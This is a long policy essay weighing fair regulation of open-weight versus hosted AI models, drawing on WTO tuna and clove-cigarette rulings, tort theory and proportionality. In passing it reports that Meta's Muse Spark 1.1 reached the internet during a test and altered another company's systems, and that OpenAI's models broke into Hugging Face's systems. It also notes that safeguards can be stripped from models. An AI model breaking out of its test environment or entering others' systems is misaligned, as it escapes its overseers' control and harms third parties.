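Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied on 27 July. He denied that his company had ever sought a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, though it would protect American AI companies from competition. He proposed that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be required to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with less capable models exempt. He said that open weights may be riskier, but that testing should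 establish whether they are.

Treating models equally under a single test can lead to very different rules. If testers measure what each model can do with its safeguards off and apply one pass mark, the result is a capability limit, and a hosted model fails wherever an equally capable released one would. If they test each model as its users will have it, they examine the hosted model behind its filters and the released one after someone has trained away its refusals. The result is a residual-risk limit, which open-weight models fail far more often. Amodei does not say which he wants. His suggestion that testing should reveal whether open models are riskier fits the residual-risk limit better, because a capability test would give a model the same score whether or not its weights were released.

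He also mentions work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which might make open weights safer. Tse and colleagues describe research of this kind, in which a developer confines selected abilities to separate parts of a model and leaves those parts out of the release. So far, researchers have shown this working only at small scale. If it worked in the largest models, an open-weight developer could release a model much closer to its best hosted one without breaching the ceiling.

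MacCarthy (2026) makes a clearer case for the same procedure in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objecting to the exemption of open models from the American review. During a cybersecurity test, the testing company misconfigured the environment, which let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in letting the newer model skip the review's tests because its weights would be public.

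Some people think such tests are pointless for open models because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from hosted models, by fine-tuning them or distilling their abilities into another model. That is true, but a host can refuse a fine-tuning job, so open and hosted models aren't equally safe. A better answer is that tests can also measure how dangerous a model is without its safeguards.

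MacCarthy would go further and outlaw any model that failed. He thinks the government could enforce the ban through repositories and cloud companies, and that this would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary users couldn't get them. Determined criminals with their own chips would be harder to reach, and he accepts that controlling facilities abroad would require cooperation with China.

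### Stricter limits from an open-weight developer

In a framework published in November, Concordia AI and Z.ai argued for judging releases of model weights more strictly, which is unusual because Z.ai publishes weights itself. Tse and colleagues hold that a released model becomes too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, but they do not quantify the difference.

Tse and colleagues weigh exposure against society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand the harm and recover. Exposure depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it enables them to do. A host can screen its customers, but publication exposes a model to everyone at once, from casual users with a borrowed jailbreak to organisations as well equipped as the developer. Tse and colleagues would allow more capable releases if defences improved, or if the people who use open models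 got better at finding and reporting threats.

Models then fall into one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even after somebody has removed the safeguards.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases in stages, or gives access only to vetted users.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

The green zone is stricter than the example above because safeguards that a user can remove don't count. With s at zero, a released model could have only 20 units of raw harm, a tenth of the amount allowed for a hosted model.

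Extra caution applies only to some models and some dangers. Releases well below the frontier need only simplified evaluation, while those that exceed the best hosted models need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. Tse and colleagues also leave out the risk that a model escapes human control, because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. If they are right, a government has no reason to be stricter with open models on that risk, and MacCarthy's two Muse Spark models should face the same test with the same pass mark.

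### Who would gain from stricter rules

Critics suspect that companies selling hosted models want to use safety rules to get rid of cheap competitors. Anthropic is the obvious suspect. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, it was the only leading developer not to sign the July letter, and it was preparing to go public after being valued at $965 billion in May. It had published no open-weight model. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Amodei does support tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and both would slow the Chinese developers who dominate open weights.

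Other companies with hosted models, Google and OpenAI, signed the letter over the weekend after it came out, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This is weak evidence against the idea that hosted developers all want restrictions. Masnick notes that they signed after their absence had become the story. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had repeated to journalists that the company believed in access, but he did not directly oppose a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). A company can also sign a letter against premature restrictions and later support restrictions that it considers timely.

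The letter's first signatories had commercial interests too. None sold a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, although Meta had opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers two weeks earlier. Many sold chips, cloud services or software, businesses that gain when models are cheap.

Z.ai's support for stricter limits on open releases deserves more weight because it runs against the company's apparent interest. Still, the framework is voluntary and leaves the final judgement to the developer. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a well-chosen release, in which vetted security partners examined the model first, wider access followed, and the weights came last. They do not say which zone it belonged in. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had weak safeguards. This matters less if Z.ai had judged the model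 safe enough without any, but the framework contains no evidence that Z.ai had made that judgement.

None of these motives shows whether a stricter rule is fair. A clean restaurant may lobby for hygiene inspections out of greed, because they hurt its dirty competitors, but the inspections are still fair if the inspector visits every kitchen and closes only the dangerous ones. Similarly, a rule about AI models is protectionist to the extent that it burdens open-weight developers more than their extra risk justifies, or spares hosted models that are just as dangerous. A flat ban on publishing weights has the first problem because it stops harmless models too. A residual-risk limit avoids both problems if regulators test the hosts' safeguards instead of relying on the hosts' claims about them.

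### Tuna, dolphins and calibrated rules

International trade law has a well-developed version of this test. In *US – Tuna II (Mexico)*, the World Trade Organization (WTO) spent ten years deciding whether the United States could apply stricter rules to a more dangerous method of catching tuna that one country's fleet used far more than others did.

In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna tend to swim with dolphins. Crews there can catch tuna by looking for dolphins and closing a large net, called a purse seine, around both. This practice, known as setting on dolphins, kills and injures many dolphins. American law denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught this way in the region. Coglianese and Sapir (2016) report in *Risk and Regulatory Calibration* that at least two thirds of Mexico's purse-seine fleet fished there by setting on dolphins, while most American crews had stopped doing so.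 The law therefore treated Mexican tuna worse, even though it did not mention Mexico's fleet.

Under Article 2.1 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country must treat imported goods no less favourably than similar goods made at home or imported from elsewhere. The WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, allows an exception when the harm to imports stems "exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". In the tuna case, which Mexico brought in 2008, this came to mean that the differences between the rules had to be calibrated to the risks to dolphins.

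| Date | Tribunal | Ruling on the American rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Panel | Not discriminatory, but more restrictive of trade than necessary |
| 2012 | Appellate Body | Discriminatory |
| April 2015 | Panel, on rules revised in 2013 | Refusing the label for setting on dolphins is lawful, but the extra paperwork is discriminatory |
| November 2015 | Appellate Body, on the same rules | Still discriminatory |
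| 2018 | Appellate Body, on rules revised in 2016 | Calibrated to risk, and lawful |

The United States lost in 2012 even though the WTO Appellate Body accepted that setting on dolphins, Mexico's method, was particularly harmful. It lost because its rules dealt fully with the danger from that method but did not address the dangers from others. Crews using other methods outside the eastern tropical Pacific could generally get the label without certifying that they had killed no dolphins. Yet in parts of the western Pacific, observers had recorded at least as many dolphin deaths as in the eastern fishery, where the count was about 1,000 to 1,200 a year.

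A government that strictly controlled open weights but did nothing about hosted models that break out of their tests would have the same problem. It could be right about the danger of release and still treat open-weight developers unfairly. It could address this by tightening the rules for hosted models instead of relaxing those for open weights. The United States took this approach with tuna in 2013 and 2016, when it kept its refusal to label tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins as "dolphin-safe" and tightened the requirements for other fisheries.

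The 2012 ruling also required Mexico to make an initial case that the law was discriminatory, but it required the United States to prove that the differences in treatment matched the risks. The signatories of the July letter could likewise ask any government that wants stricter rules for open weights to produce the evidence for them.

The United States argued that independent observers on every boat would cost too much. The Appellate Body replied that a captain's certificate might be enough instead where the danger was lower. Similarly, a government can be even-handed without imposing identical duties on every AI developer.

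The United States lost for the second time in November 2015, over a detail of its observer rules. Outside the eastern tropical Pacific, officials could require an observer on purse-seine boats if tuna and dolphins regularly swam together, but on other boats only if dolphins were regularly dying. The Appellate Body thought that two fisheries equally dangerous to dolphins could therefore face different rules. Coglianese and Sapir criticise this decision because the tribunal said it needed to compare the overall risks, found that it lacked the evidence, and ruled against the United States anyway. They also complain that the tribunals kept changing which distinction they examined and never seriously considered some obvious ones, such as the differences between species of dolphin. Any detailed law contains many distinctions, so a determined opponent can nearly always find one that doesn't match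 the risk perfectly.

By 2018 the WTO Appellate Body had a clearer method: a tribunal first assesses the relative risks of the different fishing methods and areas, then decides whether the differences between the rules are commensurate with those risks. Setting on dolphins proved significantly more dangerous than other methods, and the stricter certification and tracking rules for large purse-seine boats in the eastern tropical Pacific matched the special risk there. In defending the panels' decision, the Office of the US Trade Representative pointed out that they had accepted that a measure can be calibrated without being "completely error-proof".

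The result depended on how the Appellate Body measured risk. Mexico wanted it to consider total deaths and the effect on whole dolphin populations. It mainly compared the harm done each time a crew set its net, because the law aimed to protect individual dolphins.

The same choice matters for AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to misuse a popular hosted model, whose safeguards stop 90 per cent of them, and 100 attempts to misuse a released model, whose safeguards stop 30 per cent. An attempt is seven times as likely to succeed with the released model, but 100 attempts succeed with the hosted model and only 70 with the released one. A regulator who wants to limit total harm should be more worried about the hosted model. The 20-unit ceiling in the earlier example applies to total harm, so a host with very many users would get no allowance for its low failure rate.

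### Clove and menthol cigarettes

*US – Clove Cigarettes*, also decided in 2012, is an example of an illegitimate distinction. A 2009 American law banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, to make smoking less attractive to young people, but exempted menthol. Nearly all the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while American companies produced most of the menthol cigarettes, which made up about 26 per cent of the American market.

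Clove and menthol both hide the harshness of tobacco, which makes it easier to start smoking. The reason for banning clove therefore applied equally to menthol, and the WTO Appellate Body found that the law discriminated against Indonesia. The United States argued that a menthol ban would send millions of smokers into withdrawal and create a black market. The tribunal was unconvinced, because the addictive ingredient is nicotine and menthol smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes. It added that the United States was free to ban clove cigarettes, provided it did so consistently.

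In the tuna case, Mexican crews used a fishing method that was more dangerous to dolphins than the methods most of their competitors used. A rule that restricts open weights because nobody can recall them is closer to this case, since hosted models can be withdrawn. Clove cigarettes, however, had the same harmful feature as menthol cigarettes, which the law exempted. A rule that restricted foreign open-weight models and exempted American ones with the same abilities would be closer to that exemption.

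### Limits of the comparison

The WTO rules protect foreign goods, not business models, so China could complain about an American rule that fell mainly on Chinese releases, but an American developer of open models could not. The technical barriers agreement covers only goods, and hosted access to a model looks more like a service. The tuna rulings are therefore more useful for thinking about fairness than for deciding a legal dispute over AI.

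The American tuna rules were also milder than many proposals for open weights. Mexican companies could still sell their tuna in the United States without the label, but a developer barred from publishing its weights cannot offer an open-weight model at all. A heavier restriction needs a stronger justification, so a difference in risk large enough to justify withholding a label may not justify prohibiting a release.

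In finding no discrimination, the 2011 panel relied on the fact that fishing crews could change their method and still catch tuna. Fleets from Ecuador had expanded in the same waters without setting on dolphins. A developer, by contrast, has no way to publish weights that it can later take back. It can reduce the danger by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but part of the extra risk comes from openness itself.

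The evidence is also different, because observers could count dead dolphins but nobody can count misuses of AI on private machines. In 2012 the WTO's tribunals had detailed records from the closely monitored eastern fishery and only scattered studies from elsewhere, but by 2018 they had enough data to compare fishing methods. With AI, only the hosts have records. If a regulator compared recorded incidents, hosted models would look worse because they are monitored, and hosts would have a reason to stop monitoring.

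## Burdens in proportion to risk

A rule can treat open and hosted models even-handedly and still burden the people it binds too heavily. The fifth premise of the argument for heavier restriction is that it is fair to impose the added burden on those who would bear it. For developers, the usual reason is that whoever creates more risk should bear more of the burden of controlling it.

### Risks that run one way

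The American legal scholar George Fletcher defended this idea in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Tort law decides who pays when one person injures another. Courts make some people pay only if they were careless, and others even if they took every care. Fletcher argued that reciprocity explains the difference. On his account, victims can claim compensation when the risk they faced was "greater in degree and different in order" than any they imposed in return. Drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, so none of them owes compensation for an accident unless he drove badly. A pilot whose plane falls on a house must pay however well he flew, because the people inside posed no comparable danger to him. If two planes collide, the pilots are in the same position as the drivers.

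A company that publishes a model able to build working cyberattacks resembles the pilot. If a criminal uses the model against a hospital with old computers, the hospital has done nothing that endangers the company. Most releases aren't like this, because people who write and run software already expose one another to bugs and abuse, and a small language model adds little to that risk. Fletcher's principle therefore supports burdens only on releases above some level of danger. The principle also applies to hosts. Hugging Face was not putting OpenAI at any comparable risk when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July.

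Fletcher was explaining who should pay after harm has happened. The pilot in his example may fly as often as he likes, as long as he pays for what he destroys. The principle supports charging publishers for one-way risks more strongly than it supports forbidding them to publish.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks when anyone may impose a risk on others. He starts from the presumption that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, that right would forbid driving and most of industry, so it needs exceptions. Hansson rejects the common exception for activities whose total benefits outweigh their total risks, because it lets large gains for some people excuse losses for others. He instead accepts exposing someone to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that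 person's advantage.

Suppose a release is worth 10 units to each of 900 users and imposes an expected harm of 20 units on each of 100 other people. The net gain is 7,000 units, so the release would pass a simple cost-benefit analysis. By Hansson's condition, the 100 who only lose have a complaint. But the condition applies to a whole system of risk-taking, and they may gain safer software or cheaper services from other open releases. If the system as a whole leaves them better off and shares its risks and benefits fairly, their exposure is acceptable. If it doesn't, somebody has to make the releases safer or share more of the gains with them.

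A publisher therefore can't justify a release to the hospital by pointing to the model's millions of satisfied users. It has to show how the hospital itself benefits when companies publish such models, and why a more careful arrangement would not serve the hospital better. Fletcher's principle is stricter for the publisher, since a pilot has to pay for the damage he causes even if flying is beneficial.

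### Misuse by other people

Publishers can answer that someone else carries out any attack on a hospital. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. As the flames are dying, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. They say that only the second man caused the forest fire, because a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the chain of causation. A criminal who fine-tunes a downloaded model to attack a hospital seems to resemble the second man.

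Dries Buytaert makes a similar distinction for software in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for building websites. He argues that if someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent site, the site's owner, who controls its content, is responsible.

Hart and Honoré accepted that people can be liable for giving others the opportunity to do harm. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The court made the decorator pay, even though the thief had freely chosen to steal, because theft was the very danger the decorator should have guarded against by locking the door.

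Developers of capable open-weight models can foresee misuse at least as easily. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already carries thousands of models from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to perform malicious tasks in internal tests, so the company had certainly considered the possibility of misuse.

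Foreseeable misuse alone doesn't justify heavier restrictions, because every maker of kitchen knives can foresee a stabbing. Foreseeability matters more when the harm is severe, when the product greatly increases what a criminal can do, and when nobody else will have a good chance to intervene. A kitchen knife doesn't meet the first two conditions, but a model that helped a novice make a pathogen could meet all three.

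Buytaert argues that responsibility should follow control, which leads to a similar result. The developer controls testing and release, the companies that build products control what a model can access, and users control deliberate misuse. He compares this with drink-driving, where the law punishes the driver but many American states also hold a bar liable for serving someone visibly drunk. The comparison fits hosts better than publishers, since a bartender can see the customer but a publisher never meets most of its users. A publisher makes one decision for all of them, so its main duty is to make that decision carefully, which is much less than answering for every crime that follows.

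Other companies can share the burden. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which favours wide availability of open models, argues that firms providing access to a model are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's licence for that model requires the largest of these firms to pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially. The requirement covers any business that sells access to the model or fine-tuning of it and has revenue above $10 billion in twelve months. It burdens Z.ai's biggest potential competitors, and Z.ai decides what the review involves. A government could impose a similar duty with published standards.

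### Charging for a gift

Published weights are close to what economists call a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which nobody can easily be kept from using. A publisher pays for the training and then gives away most of the benefit, so charging it for all the risk could stop it from publishing models that would do far more good than harm.

Suppose a release brings 100 units of benefit, and the publisher keeps a tenth of that through publicity and sales of hosted access. The table shows what the publisher gains overall under different charges.

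| Expected harm | Net gain to everyone | Publisher pays nothing | Publisher pays for all the harm | Publisher pays for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| 150 | −50 | 10 | −140 | −5 |

A publisher that pays for none of the harm will release both models, including the one that does more harm than good. If it must pay for all the harm, it will release neither. It will make the right choice about each model if it pays the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. In general, a publisher that keeps a share *a* of benefit *B* and pays the same share of harm *H* gains *a* × (*B* − *H*), which is positive exactly when the benefit exceeds the harm.

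Somebody still bears the remaining nine tenths of the harm. If the public receives most of the benefit, public funds could cover it, but under Fletcher's principle the publisher would pay the whole cost. Hansson's condition allows more sharing of the cost, as long as the people at risk end up better off.

The publisher's share of the benefit from releasing weights is hard to measure. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) estimates that training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million and notes that firms give up revenue by allowing downloads. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* observes that a free release can make an obscure lab famous and still lose it money. It also reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, the company's research team favoured openness while its marketing team wanted the stronger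 revenue of a closed model. Even a modest charge on releasing weights could lead a company divided in this way to host its model instead.

This objection is strongest for models whose benefits clearly exceed their harms. It does not justify subsidising a release that would leave the public worse off, and the harms of such a release spread as freely as its benefits.

### Small and academic developers

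Safety testing costs about the same for rich and poor developers. A $2 million assessment would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $200 million training run, but it would double the cost of a $2 million academic project. Buytaert warns that rules that only the largest laboratories can satisfy might protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

The obvious remedy is to exempt models below a capability threshold. This follows from Fletcher's principle, since a weak model adds little to ordinary background risk. Exempting small companies would be harder to defend, because a dangerous model does just as much harm when its developer has few staff.

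Training computation is a convenient but unreliable measure of capability. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of its model, states that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to later training. In Z.ai's longer test on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in building attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 39. A regulator who counted only the computation used to train the base model would have seen no difference between the two.

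A cheap screening test can catch more of these changes. If screening costs $10,000 and sends one academic model in a hundred on to the $2 million assessment, the average cost per model is $30,000. A university whose model needs the full assessment would still face a ruinous bill, so the government should pay for that assessment or carry it out. Government testers can work quickly. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking ability between those dates.

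Exemptions can also hurt the developers they are meant to help. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some people in the industry fear the apparent exclusion of open models from the American review will push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved". Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. An exempt developer should be allowed to volunteer for testing, ideally at public expense, so that it can earn the same approval as its larger rivals.

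### Whether a lighter measure would do

Thresholds settle who carries a burden, but not how heavy it should be. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union judge restrictions on people's freedom by a test of proportionality. The government must have a legitimate aim, and its measure must then be:

- **suitable**, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim;
- **necessary**, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim as well;
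- **balanced**, meaning that the benefit justifies the burden.

In 1958 the German Federal Constitutional Court used this reasoning to strike down a Bavarian law that let officials refuse to license a new pharmacy if the area already had enough of them. The court agreed that protecting public health was important, but thought Bavaria could protect it with milder rules on how pharmacists made and sold medicines. It held that legislators must begin with the mildest kind of rule, and may move to a stricter kind only if they show that the milder one would not contain the danger.

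A stricter measure can still be necessary when a less restrictive one would work less well. Suppose a delay would prevent 60 units of harm and impose 10 units of burden, while a permanent ban would prevent 80 and impose 50. The ban passes the test of necessity because the delay would prevent less harm. But the ban fails the test of balance because it would add 40 units of burden to prevent only 20 more units of harm.

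The ladder of restrictions runs from disclosure to prohibition, and the proportionality test gives a different answer at each step.

Disclosure is the easiest measure to justify because it helps the companies that build on a model and imposes little burden. But it does nothing to stop criminals, so it can't replace the other measures where the aim is to prevent misuse.

Compulsory testing is suitable because a developer can't disclose an ability it has never measured. Voluntary testing would be less restrictive, but Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Tests can also show that a heavier restriction isn't needed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in the joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing on any of the 41 ExploitBench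 tasks. The most capable hosted models did so on 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off.

A lower danger threshold for releases is necessary if testing reveals a serious danger and the developer remains free to ignore it. The threshold should cover only harms that hosting the model instead would reduce. Özcan and colleagues want stricter conditions for more advanced models, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that China may introduce "tiered governance". Before blocking a release under this threshold, a regulator should ask whether the developer could remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest.

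### Z.ai's delay

The next burden is delay. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The model's hacking ability had grown faster during training than the company expected. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

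The public could use the hosted model from the start, with subscriptions from $18 a month. eWeek reports that Z.ai gave only vetted security partners access to sensitive features for building attacks. Those partners used the model in what Axios describes as controlled environments. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

According to noze, an Italian technology company, the weights came out on 25 August, three days before the deadline. By 2 September people had downloaded them 94,403 times, and the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash 441,348 times. Volunteers had already made compressed versions of the full model that run on less powerful hardware.

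Strengthening the safeguards was a weak reason to wait. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training carries over when someone downloads the weights, and CAISI had already warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

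Giving defenders a head start was a better reason, but 11 days is very short. With Commey's illustrative rates for software, the head-start formula gives an 11-day delay about a 7 per cent chance of success. The full two weeks would have raised that to 9 per cent, three months to about 41 per cent and six months to nearly 60 per cent. Defenders with access to stronger hosted models had already had more time. Still, a longer delay could have helped, because attackers had no equally capable open-weight model. In Z.ai's comparison on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent.

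The wait also placed little burden on most users, who could work with the hosted model in the meantime. Only those who needed a private copy lost much. Z.ai's delay therefore easily passes the test of balance, even though it probably prevented little harm. A three-month delay would be a heavier burden, but might well pass too.

Z.ai weakened the delay by announcing the release date in advance. If its partners had found something alarming, the company would have had to break a public promise in order to act on it. A better rule would set a minimum period and make publication depend on what testers found. The regulator would have a deadline to object, so that the delay could not continue indefinitely. The quiet month after the release and the rush of software flaws in October do not show whether such a rule would have prevented any attacks.

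### Evidence for blocking a release

Limiting access to vetted users is harder to justify than delaying release, because it shuts out everyone else indefinitely. It is necessary only if the danger will outlast any reasonable delay, as it might with a model that helps people make pathogens. Even then, a regulator should review the restriction regularly, since better defences or an equally capable model elsewhere could remove the reason for it.

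A ban on publishing all weights fails the test of necessity for the same reason as Bavaria's limit on pharmacies. Testing can separate the many harmless models from the few that may be dangerous. A ban on one particular model is a more serious possibility, and Buytaert argues that it requires extraordinary evidence. He would want clear evidence of two things:

1. The release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do.
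2. Blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger, and would not just move it to another country or distribution channel.

He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or comparable damage to society, which excludes ordinary fraud. He would also block a release only when product safeguards and rules on their use could not prevent the danger in time. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

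Buytaert's conditions closely match the legal test. Evidence that blocking would reduce the danger shows it is suitable, and his preference for safeguards in products is a version of the necessity requirement. A ban that applied only to American companies would often fail his second condition.

The demand for extraordinary evidence should not require proof that disaster is likely. Blocking a release is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a catastrophe, multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do, exceeds the harm done by blocking. If blocking does 10 units of harm and the catastrophe would do 1,000, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. A government could still reasonably demand strong evidence that the chance was that high, such as repeated trials in which the model helped novices complete dangerous laboratory work.

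A short delay should require less evidence than blocking a release, since a mistaken delay makes users wait only a few months. Buytaert applies his two conditions only to blocking a release and accepts testing requirements without them, so a brief pause to finish those tests seems compatible with his view.

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech may also limit restrictions on weights, but legal scholars disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language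 models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". Restrictions would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test much like necessity. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional but safety laws need not be. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965): the censor had to prove that a film was unprotected, any restraint before a court ruled had to be brief, and the court had to decide promptly. Under a similar licensing system for weights, the government would have to go to court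 quickly to keep a release blocked, and it would carry the burden of proof.

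## Which developers and countries would bear the cost

A rule on publishing weights can fall mainly on China even if it doesn't mention the country, because Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that American companies once led in both open and closed models but have lost the lead in open ones. Such a rule would also burden those who adapt models trained by others, such as a food-delivery company in San Francisco and the team behind a national language model in Chile.

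### Developers who publish

The main Chinese publishers of model weights are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Mistral publishes weights in France, and Amazon, Meta and Nvidia in the United States. Google and OpenAI publish some smaller models, such as Gemma and gpt-oss, but keep their best models closed, and Anthropic publishes none. In China, according to the Jamestown Foundation, ByteDance also keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API.

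Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best hosted models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If every government prohibited developers from publishing models stronger than today's best hosted ones, and both gaps held, Moonshot would reach the limit in about three months and Amazon three months later. During those three months between them, the rule would stop only Chinese companies, much as the American tuna rules burdened Mexico's fleet without mentioning it. The order might be different for a limit on hacking ability, since Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's.

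A developer barred from publishing its weights can still sell hosted access, but this is a worse fallback for Chinese companies than for American ones. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because people there "just don't accept your API". Hosting also takes chips, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, according to the Jamestown Foundation. When a company publishes its weights, the users supply the chips. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that this moves the computing costs to the client countries.

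Still, Chinese companies can earn money from hosting. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since the company released Kimi K3. Publicity from the open weights may have brought in some of its API customers.

A rule against publishing a model doesn't affect a developer that would have kept it private anyway. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said its Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. In Meta's internal tests, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Alibaba has also signalled that it will publish less. A legal limit would therefore restrict Meta and Alibaba less than Moonshot or Z.ai, which have kept publishing their flagship models.

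### Businesses and public bodies

Many companies build products on weights that others have published. During a seven-month inquiry into why American companies adopt Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees attribute the adoption to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. Lohn adds that companies can run Chinese models on their own servers and so avoid sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet.

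If future releases were restricted, these companies would keep the copies they already have but lose the next version, and with it a cheap alternative that limits what hosted providers can charge. The committees found much of the use hard to track, so nobody can reliably estimate the total loss. The chairmen estimate that replacing a model already built into other products can take a company months.

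A rule that applied only to dangerous models would most hurt users who need abilities close to the frontier and can't send their data to an outside host. It would not affect users who need only a modest model, such as the Swiss canton of Ticino. Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a national model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and the result translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

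### National models

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks projects by governments outside the United States and China that aim to reduce their dependence on foreign AI. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 such projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Most build data centres or provide computing power, and about a third develop or adapt a model.

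According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 25 of the model projects disclose which existing model they started from, and 14 of those used Meta's Llama. Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second. About three fifths of the foreign base models are American. Alibaba's Qwen was almost absent before 2025, but projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now use it. An essay by Consensus Drift, whose author helped compile the index, names some of the models.

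| Place | National model | Open weights it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Latam-GPT | Llama |
| Greece | Krikri | Llama |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | Llama |
| Taiwan | TAIDE | Llama |
| Bulgaria | BgGPT | Mistral, wholly or partly |
| Poland | PLLuM | Mistral, wholly or partly |
| Singapore | SEA-LION | Qwen |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Think | Qwen 2.5 |

Ukraine has chosen Gemma for its national model, as one of its officials explains in a Tony Blair Institute publication. Dependence on other people's weights is greatest in poorer regions. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites an index in which adapted open models make up nearly 80 per cent of sovereign AI activity in Africa and Central Asia.

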